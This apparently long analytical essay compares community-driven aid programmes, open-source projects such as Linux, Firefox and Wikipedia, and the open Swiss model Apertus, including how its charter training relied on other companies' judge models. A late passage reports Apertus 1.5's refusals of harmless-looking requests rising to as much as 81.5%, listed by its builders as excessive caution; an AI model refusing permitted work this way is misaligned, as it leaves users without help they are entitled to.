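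That result is weaker than it seems, because richer and poorer households wanted much the same things to begin with. A leader who consulted only his friends could have produced the same result. Labonne and Chase also found that in more unequal villages, the elected leader was more likely to override the community's preferences. Those leaders were also better at influencing the competition for funding, so among equally poor villages, the more unequal ones were more likely to win it.

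*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) tested whether changing how villages choose projects changes which projects they choose. The experiment covered 49 Indonesian villages in a national programme where each village proposed one general project and one chosen only by women. Small meetings in each hamlet, a cluster of houses within the village, first listed ideas. In 32 villages, chosen at random, meetings of representatives then picked from the list as usual. In the other 17, all adults could vote by ballot on the general project, and all women could vote on the women's project.

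About 48 people attended a typical meeting, out of an average village population of 2,200. The ballots drew 807 voters on average, or 79% of those eligible. Yet villages chose nearly the same types of general project either way. Roads and bridges made up 61% of the choices at meetings and 59% of those by ballot.

Voting changed the women's projects more. It moved them towards poorer hamlets, but also towards the types of project that village leaders preferred. Roads and bridges rose from 32% to 47% of the women's projects, although women were less keen on roads than men were. With so few villages, chance could explain the change in project types, but the evidence for the move to poorer hamlets is stronger.

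Olken suggests this happened because the vote changed who chose from the list but not who wrote it. In an invented example, three hamlets have 40, 35 and 25 women voters. Every woman most wants a water supply in her own hamlet, would accept a road there, and has no use for anything built elsewhere. The 40 live in the poorest hamlet, whose leaders have proposed a road. The other two hamlets have proposed water supplies.

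If the richest hamlet dominates the meeting, the village proposes a water supply there. If the women vote instead, each backs her own hamlet's project, and the poorest hamlet's road wins with 40 votes. The vote shifts power to the poorest hamlet, but the village now asks for a road when all 100 women would rather have water. If the 40 women had written their own hamlet's proposal, their votes would have won them a water supply.

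The data give this account some support. The poorest hamlet in a village was 19 percentage points more likely than the richest to propose a road as its women's project, though the difference could be due to chance.

Villagers liked voting much better than meetings. With voting, the share who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share who expected to benefit from it was 18 points higher. Satisfaction was still higher after Olken accounted for the project's type and location and whether it was the respondent's favourite. For the women's project, satisfaction was clearly higher only among women, the only people who could vote on it. So people seem to have valued taking part, even when the result was nearly the same. Villagers gave these opinions about proposals, before anything was built.

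Voting made more difference in Afghanistan, where the average grant was $33,000, much more than in Sierra Leone. In *Direct democracy and resource allocation*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017) randomly assigned 250 villages to choose projects by secret ballot or at consultation meetings, after which an elected village council decided. Ballots reduced local elites' influence over both the type of project and its location. Casey adds that ballots moved projects further from the village headman's house. In an earlier working paper, Beath and colleagues found that elites influenced the results of consultations but not those of ballots, which mainly followed citizens' preferences.

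Even an elected council gave powerful men more of what they wanted than a direct vote did. But the choice of method had no detectable effect on how much households benefited. People in villages that voted directly had a better opinion of local government, though this difference had faded by the final survey. These results and the Indonesian ones suggest that a direct vote helps most where leaders and villagers want different things and the options include something villagers want.

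### When does a leader's influence become capture?

Elite capture happens when the better-off or better-connected members of a group take over what a funder meant for the whole group. In a milder form, often called elite control, leaders dominate the decision but choose something that others also want. The two differ in who benefits, but they can look identical at a meeting because a few confident people do the talking in both cases.

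Researchers in Sierra Leone tested whether individuals would take a shared resource for themselves. They gave a plastic sheet, without conditions, to every village in the GoBifo trial, knowing that people could use it to dry everyone's grain or to patch one family's roof. When they made a surprise visit several weeks later, nine in ten villages were using the sheet, and 86% of those had put it to a public use. There was little private capture for GoBifo to prevent, and the program had made no difference to how much occurred.

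Other places did less well. Hatlebakk's *Community driven development in fragile contexts* (2022) cites a study of the Philippine programme in which attendance at village assemblies rose only among households that weren't poor. In Gambia, villages often spent their grants on tractors and other farm equipment, which may have helped larger landowners most. Households in those villages later traded with and helped one another less than households elsewhere, and the decline seemed greatest among marginalised groups.

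Some researchers object to the way donors use the idea of elite capture. Shapland, van Paassen and Almekinders, in *Employing the Elite Capture Critique to Legitimize Top-Down Control of Development Resources*, point out that aid professionals call it capture when village leaders control a project's money, but good management when an aid agency does. Most of the first 100 articles in their search for "elite capture" were about local leaders in poor countries, and hardly any considered whether donors and charities were taking a share. Yet incomes within a village can be very equal. In 177 Senegalese villages, the Gini coefficient was between 0.14 and 0.18, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1.

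Shapland and colleagues' strongest point is that if local leaders divert a tenth of a grant, that is a reason for central control only if the centre would waste less. They found just two case studies that bear on this, and in both, such capture was small compared with the mistakes central agencies made in choosing whom to help. They also note that villagers often see nothing wrong in what outsiders call capture. They admit that this finding is harder to interpret, because people who depend on a powerful neighbour may learn to accept what he takes.

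Hatlebakk offers a more practical reason for villagers' tolerance. Where villages compete for funds, a forceful leader may bring in money that would otherwise go elsewhere, and residents may think it fair that he gets a share in return. The unequal Philippine villages fit this description. A funder can weaken the leader's bargaining position by fixing each village's grant in advance, as GoBifo did, so that the village doesn't depend on him to get it.

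Funders may also be better placed than villagers to prevent theft. In an earlier Indonesian experiment that Casey describes, handing out invitations to meetings about a road project's accounts raised attendance by 40% without a corresponding drop in missing money. Raising the chance of a central government audit cut missing spending by 8 percentage points. Auditors can measure a road and punish somebody if it is too thin, while a villager at a meeting might only notice that it looks thin.

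### What remained years later

Researchers returned to all 236 villages of the GoBifo trial in 2016, more than a decade after the project began. Participating villages still had about as large an advantage in local facilities as they had in 2009. For example, they were nearly three times as likely to have a working grain store as the other villages, where only 12% had one. The economic benefit had shrunk by about a third but was still substantial. That is a better record than many aid projects have, and it suggests that villagers had chosen things they were willing to maintain.

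Another experiment in the same villages tested whether experience with GoBifo helped people win a new grant. Local governments were running a competition for small infrastructure projects, and the village chief would normally have led the application. Researchers asked each village to name five skilled residents, then gave those residents and the chief a written test. They encouraged some villages, chosen by lottery, to let the top scorer lead. These villages wrote better applications and were more likely to win. In Hatlebakk's reading, years of GoBifo contributed little by themselves, though training the skilled residents helped most in GoBifo villages. The villages already had capable people, but the usual way of choosing leaders passed them over.

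Leight, Clark and Reynolds (2026), in *Community-driven development, governance, and collective action*, are more optimistic than the earlier reviews about lasting changes in how communities run themselves. They report that villages that took part in GoBifo coped better with the 2014 Ebola crisis. They also report that village councils created by the Afghan programme kept working after the Taliban took power in August 2021, and were effective at identifying people for a cash-aid programme the following year. Spark Microgrants, which employs two of the three authors, paid for the overview.

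The Afghan councils' survival is impressive, but it contradicts the earlier trials less than it might seem to. When researchers asked councils to distribute food aid, the councils directed it to poor households better than customary leaders did. In villages where a council existed but had no clear role in distributing the aid, more of it disappeared. The councils that helped with cash aid in 2022 also had a definite job, given to them by an outside programme. In Congo, where the grants and the early training were much smaller, a study eight years after Tuungane began found better school and clinic buildings but no improvement in health, education, incomes or governance.

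### What exactly did people control?

"Participation" covers several kinds of power, and these studies suggest that they have different effects.

Consultation is the weakest kind of control. *Citizen engagement in public services in low- and middle-income countries* (Waddington, Sonnenfeld and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 35 programmes that gave citizens information, asked for their feedback or involved them in planning public services. People became more engaged, and services often improved where citizens dealt directly with staff, as in a clinic. But public spending, staff motivation and corruption usually stayed the same. Members of the public who send OpenAI comments on its specification have about as much power as the citizens in these programmes.

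Choosing from a menu gives people more control, because someone has to act on their choice. The Indonesian voters had this power. It made them much more satisfied but changed the general projects very little. An AI company could likewise let its users vote between two versions of a model and find that they liked the result better, even if both versions served the same people. Voters' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the result represents them.

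Setting the agenda means deciding which options people can choose from. It is easy to overlook because it happens in small meetings before the public is involved, or in the funder's list of permitted projects. A community that adapts an existing model faces a similar limit, because it starts from the few models that other people thought worth building.

Controlling the budget lets a community hire its own contractor or change its mind halfway through. Villages with this power built useful things at low cost. But the funder still decided the grant's size and end date, and those decisions affected people's behavior more than the training did.

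Whether community control helps may also depend on which decisions the community makes. Hatlebakk describes a study of 132 projects, mostly irrigation and river works, in 99 villages in northern Pakistan. Projects were in better repair where residents had helped with non-technical decisions, such as which project to build and who could use it, but in worse repair where they had helped with technical ones, such as design and scale. For AI, this would suggest letting a community say what a model should do and leaving the method to engineers, but the two are harder to separate in a language model than in an irrigation channel, because some of the technical settings also determine how much minorities count.

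## Whom have open-source software projects served?

Villages in the aid programmes controlled some of the money but had to follow the funder's rules. Open-source software gives people a different kind of control, because anyone may change a program without asking the people who wrote it or paid for it. Projects also keep public records of who wrote what, so researchers can check who has used that freedom.

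### What a licence grants

Copyright law normally forbids copying or altering a program without the owner's permission. An open-source licence gives that permission to everyone in advance. Anyone may use the program for any purpose, study its source code (the text that programmers write), change it, and share the original or their own version.

*The Open Source Definition* (2007) lists the conditions a licence must meet to be approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation. Someone who gets a copy of the software second-hand must have the same rights as the first recipient. The licence also may not discriminate against any person or group, so developers can't use it to exclude a competitor or an army.

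The licence doesn't give anyone a say in the main project. Each project's maintainers decide which changes go into the official version, and they may refuse a change for any reason or never reply. The person who wrote the change can keep it in a private copy, but may have to redo the work whenever the official version is updated.

### Leaving a project and having a voice in it

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Open-source licences guarantee an unusually strong form of exit, because people who leave can copy the whole program and develop it separately, which programmers call forking.

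Forks have rescued users, many of whom never wrote any of the code, from an owner's decisions. In 2010 Oracle bought Sun Microsystems, the main sponsor of OpenOffice.org, a free office suite. Developers who distrusted the new owner forked the code and launched LibreOffice, which volunteers and companies still develop. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, dropped its open-source licence. Within about a week the Linux Foundation, an industry body that hosts open-source projects, announced a fork named Valkey with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis brought back an open-source licence the following year.

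But someone has to maintain a fork, and Valkey's backers were large companies whose businesses relied on Redis. Users who can't program can switch only to a fork that someone else maintains. Forks also start without the original's reputation. The Open Source Initiative allows licences to require a new name for a changed version, and the Debian project, which distributes Linux, shipped Firefox as "Iceweasel" for about ten years after a trademark dispute with Mozilla. In a 2026 Linux Foundation survey, commercial open-source companies ranked brand and trust, which a fork can't copy, rather than code as their top competitive advantage.

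### People who build for themselves

Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained in *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) why people write software and give it away. Users often know exactly what they need, and explaining it to a manufacturer can be harder than building it. With Nikolaus Franke, he surveyed 131 technically skilled users of Apache, an open-source program that delivers web pages. About 19% had modified its security features or written new ones, and they were more satisfied than those who hadn't.

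This works well for people who can program. Everyone else has to hope that a programmer has the same problem. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours to write and would save one programmer 150 hours and 50 other people 10 hours each. The programmer writes it, and the others get it free. Now suppose a second feature also takes 100 hours to write and would save two hours for each of 100,000 people, none of whom can program. Nobody writes it, even though it would save 200,000 hours in total, compared with 650 for the first.

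For unpaid work, then, what counts is the largest benefit to any one person who is able to build:

someone builds it if the largest single benefit among people who can program > cost

A company would instead add up what all its customers might pay. It might well sell the second feature and ignore the first, so open projects and companies tend to neglect different people. Wages, grants and generosity complicate this pattern, but the pattern makes it more important who can program.

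Most open-source contributors are men. In a 2017 survey by GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, 95% of respondents were men and 3% were women. The gap persists. *Reflection on Code Contributor Demographics and Collaboration Patterns in the Rust Community* (2025) cites research on GitHub projects in which gender diversity was low in every region of the world, with only slight variation. It also cites a survey by the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects struggled to attract and keep a diverse group of contributors.

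The geographic mix of contributors has changed more. In *Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions*, Rossi and Zacchiroli (2022) used names, email addresses and time zones to estimate where the people who made 2.2 billion code changes lived. North Americans dominated at first, Europeans later joined them, and the mix of regions then kept widening.

An unrepresentative group can still build something that suits everyone when users need the same thing. Men and women everywhere want a web server to deliver pages quickly, for example. The group's makeup matters more when needs differ, as with languages or women's health, though the medical patents suggested that even then the effect is modest.

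### Linux: many funders and billions of users

Linux, the core of an operating system (its kernel), divides a computer's memory and processor time among programs. It began in 1991 as a student's hobby, but companies now pay for most of the work. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, counted 14,251 changes by 2,362 developers. People working on their own time made 4.2% of the changes, and people whose employer Corbet couldn't identify made 11.7%. Volunteers therefore wrote between 4% and 16% of the changes, and employees of known organisations and paid consultants wrote about 84%.

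Much of the code companies write fits von Hippel's account, with firms in place of individual users. AMD, which makes graphics chips, was responsible for 17% of the changed lines, and the largest contribution by a single developer was to the code that makes AMD's chips work. Customers gain from this, but AMD also needs the code to sell them chips.

A company gains more influence by deciding which changes to accept than by writing them. Linux maintainers add their names to other people's changes when they pass them on. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) groups these approvals by employer for the previous release.

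| Developers' employer | Share of changes written | Share of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| AMD | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| None (own time) | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Unknown | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Meta's employees approved more than four times as large a share of Linux changes as they wrote, while developers working on their own time approved less than half as large a share as they wrote. Still, no company's maintainers approved as much as an eighth of all changes, and maintainers often keep the role when they change jobs, which limits what an employer can demand. A funder who wanted Linux to serve only its own customers would need its competitors' engineers to approve the changes.

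Linux reaches far more people than its builders could have had in mind. According to the Linux Foundation's *Celebrating 35 Years of Linux* (2026), it runs 4 billion Android devices, more than 200 million servers and all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers. Most people who use Linux didn't choose it. On an Android phone, Google and the manufacturer decide nearly everything the owner sees, and few owners could replace the kernel. Linux has only a small share of desktop computers, where people would have to choose it themselves. The companies paying for the kernel mostly sell chips, phones and server space, so they have less reason to make Linux easy to install at home.

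The group of people able to contribute may be growing. A record 489 people made their first contribution in the 7.0 release, up from about 300 in a typical earlier release. Corbet suspects that many of them used AI tools to find and fix bugs that would otherwise have been too hard for them, but he calls this guesswork, and only 31 changes were labeled as AI-assisted. If he is right, fewer people will have to wait for a programmer who shares their problem. Contributors will still need a maintainer to accept their changes, and many newcomers don't stay long enough to become maintainers. Of the 5,424 people who first contributed between early 2019 and mid-2022, 36% contributed to only one release, and just under 20% contributed in 2025.

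### Firefox: a public mission and one large customer

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, depends on one company much more than Linux does. A non-profit foundation owns the corporation that builds Firefox, which Mozilla described in a court filing as "a mission driven corporation" that promotes an open internet. Google pays Mozilla to be Firefox's default search engine. Mozilla's chief financial officer testified in 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google, which puts Google's share of Mozilla's revenue at roughly three-quarters.

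Firefox once served a large part of the public. Fortune (2008) reported that it had passed 20% of worldwide browser use for the first time, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer had fallen below 70%. Firefox's success pressured Microsoft to improve Internet Explorer, so it also helped people who never installed Firefox. By the third quarter of 2026, Firefox accounted for 3.65% of web traffic from people and Google's Chrome for 68.6%, according to TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). On phones, Firefox's share was 0.66%. The two sources count use differently, but that difference can't explain a fall this large.

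Google's funding hasn't determined every decision Mozilla makes. Firefox kept supporting the most powerful ad blockers after Google removed the feature they relied on from Chrome, although Google depends on advertising revenue. Google's influence is clearer in Mozilla's position on competition law. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search. TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026) reports that Mehta then banned exclusive agreements for six years but let Google keep paying browser makers. When the US authorities asked an appeals court to stop the payments too, Mozilla opposed the request. MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026) quotes Mozilla's warning that it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets".

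The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter competition law, asked the same court to prohibit payments for default placement. It cited the trial court's finding that these deals had closed off a substantial share of the market to rivals. According to MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026), Mozilla replied that a ban would leave people with fewer options for privacy and security. Both could be right, since the payments can protect a search monopoly and also sustain one of the few browsers that Google doesn't control. Either way, Mozilla, which was founded to keep the web open, now has a financial reason to defend Google's payments.

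An open licence only partly protects Firefox's users. The Tor Project modifies Firefox to make a browser for people who need anonymity, such as dissidents. It doesn't need Mozilla's permission, but it relies on Mozilla's paid engineers to keep the underlying code secure. If Mozilla left the market, the Tor Project could still legally use the code, but it would have to find someone to maintain millions of lines of it.

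### Wikipedia: anyone may edit, but few do

Wikipedia is not software, but it has similar licences and removes the biggest barrier to contributing, since correcting an article takes no programming. Its readers also have more influence than the users of most software projects, because their edits usually appear in the main version at once. The Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the site carries no advertising and depends on donations and largely volunteer editors. If von Hippel's problem were only about technical skill, Wikipedia should have solved it.

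In recent surveys by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, only about one editor in seven was a woman. Wikipedia also has more biographies of men than of women. StoryData's *Wiki... Women?* cites a 2021 study by Minguillón and colleagues, which put biographies at 20% of Wikipedia's content and men at 80% of the biographies. The gap on the front pages of the Spanish and English editions had not narrowed in a decade.

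How much Wikipedia is to blame for its shortage of biographies of women depends on the comparison. Women make up half of humanity but far less than half of the politicians, generals and scientists whom earlier writers chose to record. An opinion article in *The Signpost* (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, looked at lists of "necessary articles" and called women only "somewhat under-represented". But editors' decisions also contribute to the shortage, because anyone can add an article but existing editors have a large say in whether it stays. Tripodi (2021), in *Ms. Categorized*, found that editors were more likely to nominate a woman's biography than a man's for deletion as insufficiently notable, even when the woman met the site's criteria.

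The right to leave has had mixed results, because the licence can't discriminate between volunteers escaping an owner and a government that wants to control what people read. In 2002 many volunteers on the Spanish edition of Wikipedia left to start their own encyclopedia, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would introduce advertising. It never did, but people dispute whether their departure was the reason. More recently, a group in Russia copied the Russian edition and rewrote articles on topics such as the war in Ukraine to suit the government. The Signpost has covered research on "knowledge manipulation" in this fork.

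These gaps also matter beyond Wikipedia's own readers, because AI companies train language models on its articles.

### Languages and disabilities that companies overlooked

Translation is probably the best evidence that openness has served more people. A company translates a product when it expects enough sales to cover the cost, while an open project only needs a few speakers willing to do the work. Volunteers have translated Firefox into more than 90 languages, including Guarani, Xhosa and Kaqchikel, a Mayan language of Guatemala. Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, few of which would earn a publisher enough to cover the cost.

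In small languages, there may also be nobody to notice bad work. In 2020, readers discovered that a well-meaning American teenager who didn't speak Scots had spent years writing tens of thousands of articles for the Scots Wikipedia, largely in English with altered spelling. The number of languages a project offers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves their speakers.

Blind programmers provide a better example of people building for their own community. A screen reader turns the text on a screen into speech or braille, and in 2006 the leading one for Windows cost around $1,000. That year Michael Curran, a blind Australian, began writing a free, open-source alternative called NVDA. In a 2023–24 survey of screen-reader users by the accessibility group WebAIM, about 66% said they commonly used NVDA, compared with about 61% for JAWS, its main commercial rival. Curran had both the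 need and the skill, as von Hippel's theory requires, and his work also benefited people who needed a screen reader but couldn't write one.

Sun employed engineers to develop Orca, a screen reader for Linux desktops. After Oracle bought Sun in 2010, it laid off key members of the team, leaving a much smaller group to continue the work. Oracle couldn't take the code away, but blind users couldn't make Oracle keep paying the people who understood it.

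### Better service, or only the right to adapt?

Openness broadened the range of people software served. The clearest gains went to speakers of small languages and blind computer users, whom companies had neglected or charged a great deal. Billions of people also use Linux indirectly. Corporate money contributed a lot to that reach, but Linux's licence helped attract the money, because each company could improve the kernel without fearing that a competitor would take it away.

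Open source extended the right to adapt software to everyone in the world, but only a small and mostly male minority has used it. Where that minority's needs matched other people's, as with a fast web server, the rest of the public benefited too. People with different needs were served if someone like them could build what they needed, as Curran could, or if a company had its own reasons to pay for it. People with neither could still download the code, but they could do little with it.

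Of the three tests for AI systems, open-source projects have done best on power to change, at least for people with the skill, and less well on representation. Their impartiality has depended a good deal on how many funders they had. The companies behind Linux check one another because each pays for only a fraction of it. Mozilla's licence is just as open, but its largest customer could put it out of business by leaving. The impartiality of a group releasing an open-weight AI model would likewise depend on its number of funders, and an open licence would not be enough to secure it.

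## Do open and community-built AI models serve a wider range of people?

Apertus, the Swiss public model, is a good test of what openness adds because its builders published almost everything about it. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal technical university in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released its weights, training data, code and methods in September 2025. Outside assessors checked each of these for OSAI Index's *Apertus* and found them available and well documented. This openness also makes the model's weaknesses unusually easy to find, and closed models may well have worse ones.

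### What 1,811 languages means

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, report training Apertus on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, cites estimates that non-English text makes up only around 10% of the training data for current AI models in general.

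The team then taught the model to follow instructions, using examples in 149 languages. About 46,000 of these examples were in Romansh, a Swiss national language with some 60,000 speakers and six written varieties. About 7,300 came from a collection for African languages. This was reasonable for a model built with Swiss public money, and few companies would have paid for the Romansh examples. But the builders also gave their own neighbours more attention than much larger groups elsewhere.

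A model that has read text in a language can't necessarily give good answers in it. In *Apertus 1.5*, their report on the second version of the model, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) say that the data used to train the model to follow instructions and reason covers mainly a few dozen languages, and that they did not evaluate quality in the rarest languages. They also describe an experiment in which suppressing what the model had learned about related, widely used languages made its translations of Galician and Afrikaans worse. Suppressing the smaller languages had almost no effect on the larger ones. Speakers of small languages therefore get a model that relies on a larger related language, and possibly on some of its speakers' assumptions.

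Apertus compares best with similar models on tests of languages and cultural knowledge. But the figure of 1,811 languages is a better guide to what was in its training data than to whom it can serve.

### From eleven articles to a score out of nine

The team wrote the Swiss AI Charter for questions on which people's values differ. Its eleven articles cover subjects such as response quality, preventing harm, collective decision-making and human agency. One clause requires that "ultimate control and decision-making authority always remain with humans". The team says the charter reflects Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity.

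To turn the charter into a training signal, the team began with prompts collected for OLMo 2, another fully open model. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to separate technical or factual questions from those whose answers depend on ideology. After adding prompts on contested subjects from other collections, they had 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 ordinary ones.

Three Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models wrote answers to the controversial prompts, sometimes while playing a persona. Apertus wrote ten answers of its own to each. The team then gave Qwen3-32B the whole charter, one question and one answer, and told it to reply with a single number from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), without explaining. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so the team could use all nine probabilities rather than just the likeliest number:

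score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)

If the judge gives a probability of 10% to 6, 60% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 0.6 + 4.2 + 2.4 = 7.2. Qwen3-32B also compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them.

The training method doesn't use these scores directly. It asks how an answer ranks against the ten that Apertus wrote:

reward = share of Apertus's ten answers that score no higher

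If eight of the ten answers score 7.2 or less, the reward is 0.8. Training then makes highly ranked answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Because the reward is relative, the best of ten poor answers still gets a high reward. Training therefore moves the model towards answers the judge scores higher, but doesn't ensure that any answer fully meets the charter.

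For the 380,537 ordinary prompts, the team used a ready-made reward model built from Llama and trained on 26 million comparisons.

### What 163 residents agreed to

Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote the charter before consulting the public. They then showed its articles to 163 Swiss residents, about 88% of whom passed an attention check, and asked how far chatbots should follow each one. They report average agreement of 97.3%, excluding people who were neutral or unsure, though the eleven separate figures they publish average about 96.4%. They conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

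The survey shows that few people object to any single article. But hardly anyone would want a chatbot to be rude, careless with facts or indifferent to harm, and people in most other countries would probably have agreed just as readily. The article with the least support, at 92.6%, has the most obvious drawback for users. It limits the model to educating people rather than giving advice that requires a licence, which matters to somebody who can't afford a lawyer.

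The residents also ranked the articles by importance, and overall they put knowledge and sound reasoning far ahead of the others. Collective decision-making, the article closest to Switzerland's political traditions, ranked among the least important, along with sustainability and resolving conflicts between values.

These residents could not propose an article, remove one or choose between two versions, whereas villagers in the aid programmes could at least choose between a road and a well. A more useful survey would have shown the residents two answers to the same hard question, each following some articles at the expense of others, and asked which they preferred. The project has said it plans to open the charter to wider participation. So far it has renamed it the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

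### How another builder's values get in

Broad principles leave a lot to whoever applies them. Two answers about Taiwan could both be courteous, factual and neutral in tone but put different facts first, and the charter wouldn't determine which was better. Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B made that choice, and it also decided which questions were controversial enough for the charter to apply. When the team compared several models and prompts with 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, the best match was 73%. The volunteers agreed with one another only 66% of the time, so the task was hard for people too.

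Other builders' models could therefore influence Apertus by writing the answers it learned from, scoring the answers it produced, and sorting the questions. There is good evidence that the first two can pass on values.

Christian and colleagues found that Qwen reward models favoured words about relationships even more than Gemma ones did. More training data usually shrinks such differences, but a large gap remained between one Gemma and one Llama reward model after more than 630,000 comparisons, using a training method that preserves more of the original model. The reward model used for Apertus was trained on about forty times as many comparisons, so it may have kept less of Llama's leaning towards "freedom". Qwen3-32B, which scored the controversial answers, had no such training on the values of Swiss residents, only the charter in its prompt.

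Values can also pass through answers that have nothing to do with values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually gave different answers. They measured a model's leaning as

agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means that it leans neither way.

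Researchers trained one copy of a Llama model to lean towards Democrats and another to lean towards Republicans. Each copy then answered 5,000 questions from a standard test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, and smaller "student" models learned from those answers alone. Students of the Democratic-leaning teacher agreed more with Democrats than students of the Republican-leaning one. This gap between students went in the expected direction for all three tests, for religion and education as well as party, and for students from the Qwen and OLMo families as well as Llama. It was smallest for the Qwen student.

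The researchers had given these teacher models strong leanings, and an ordinary Qwen or Llama model would pass on milder ones. The experiment still undermines the common defence that another company's model is a safe source of training data as long as nobody asks it about politics.

Apertus itself appears to have inherited a harmless trait from other AI models. Xu and colleagues report that version 1.5 sometimes says another company made it, especially in languages with less training text, which the first version didn't do. They checked the post-training examples and found none that identified the model as another company's. They suspect, but haven't proved, that the claim came from AI-written text on the web or from reasoning steps written by other models, which can carry traits a reader wouldn't notice. If a model can pick up the wrong maker's name despite a search for exactly that, a faint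 political leaning would be much harder to keep out.

A direct test would be to ask Apertus the questions about Chinese politics that separated Chinese models from American ones. Qwen has a known leaning on these questions, and nothing in the charter would lead Apertus to share it. Openness lets anyone run this test and trace the cause of a shared leaning. But openness alone does not prevent one, since whether a model was open or closed did not predict its political position on the Swiss voting questionnaire.

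### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The second version, released in July 2026, understands images and speech and can reason before it answers. It relies more on Qwen than the first did.

| Task in training | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging ordinary answers | Reward model built on Llama | Two Qwen models |
| Judging answers by the charter | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Prompts for charter training | 72,698 on controversial subjects | 8,354 on safety |
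| Released models with a separate charter stage | Small and large | Small only |

In the new charter stage, Apertus answers a question, and a judge model uses the charter to write comments on how to improve the answer. Training then brings Apertus's answers closer to those it would give if it had seen the comments.

The team tried a more independent method, in which Apertus wrote the comments itself. That version followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% for the version with Qwen as the judge. But it lost about 3% on mathematics, so the team chose Qwen. Users might well agree with that choice, but nobody asked the residents who had approved the charter.

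The larger model skips the charter stage. Early runs had damaged its mathematics, and the team traced the damage to an inconsistent software setting only after the release. Fixing it would have raised charter alignment by just 2.4%. General preference training, in which Qwen judged mostly how helpful the answers were, had already raised both models' charter scores by more than 20 points. Either the charter describes much the same behaviour as any builder would want from a good assistant, or the test of charter alignment doesn't measure the difference.

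The new version's charter training also uses a narrower set of prompts, which are about safety rather than the contested moral and political questions used for the first version. The team chose the safety prompts because they produced higher charter scores than the other collections it compared, including one that records what people in many countries want from chatbots.

Residents had ranked reliable knowledge first, but on a test of short factual questions, the new version's small model gave false answers 71.5% of the time and its large model 59.6%. Over the later stages of training, refusals on a set of harmless-looking requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 3.6% to 81.5% for the small model and from 2.9% to 67.6% for the large one. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the rate of needless refusals is lower, but Xu and colleagues list excessive caution among the model's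 known faults.

### Who uses Apertus?

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Downloads are a poor guide to use, since an organisation may download a model repeatedly or try it only once. Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs the project's community work, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions.

The known users of Apertus are mostly institutions with a particular need. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents on its own systems. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and can't easily send them to a foreign company. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes a news outlet in Basel that uses the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Other researchers at EPFL have built medical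 models on it. Officials, journalists and scientists use the model in these cases, and migrants, readers and patients may benefit without choosing it.

Commercial users are less convinced. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering residents' questions about the city, had not used it in any client's project. It found version 1.5 more useful than the first but still worse than commercial models at sticking to its sources. A specialist at Artificialy, a company in Ticino that likes Apertus for translation, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Some of that gap comes from the project's effort to respect the people who wrote its training text. When the team removed examples with restrictive licences from one training dataset, average test scores fell by about 6%.

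The public can use Apertus through other organisations' services. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot from Current AI based on Apertus. Current AI is a partnership founded at the 2025 AI summit in Paris that aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI. Alpha Chat's builders assembled it in seven weeks from open-source parts. They designed it not to pass as a person or keep people talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have used and lets them delete all their data with one click.

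Few advertising companies would choose those features, so in this case a different builder did produce a different service. But most of the difference lies in the software around the model, and Current AI didn't need to train a model or get permission from the Swiss developers to achieve it. Its users have no more say over the charter than anyone else does.

### Volunteers and a Māori broadcaster

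Researchers at two universities set Apertus's goals. Many more people helped set the goals for BLOOM, a 2022 model. Over 1,000 researchers, most of them volunteers, took part in BigScience, the year-long project that built it, which the AI company Hugging Face coordinated. French research agencies provided about €3 million worth of computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris.

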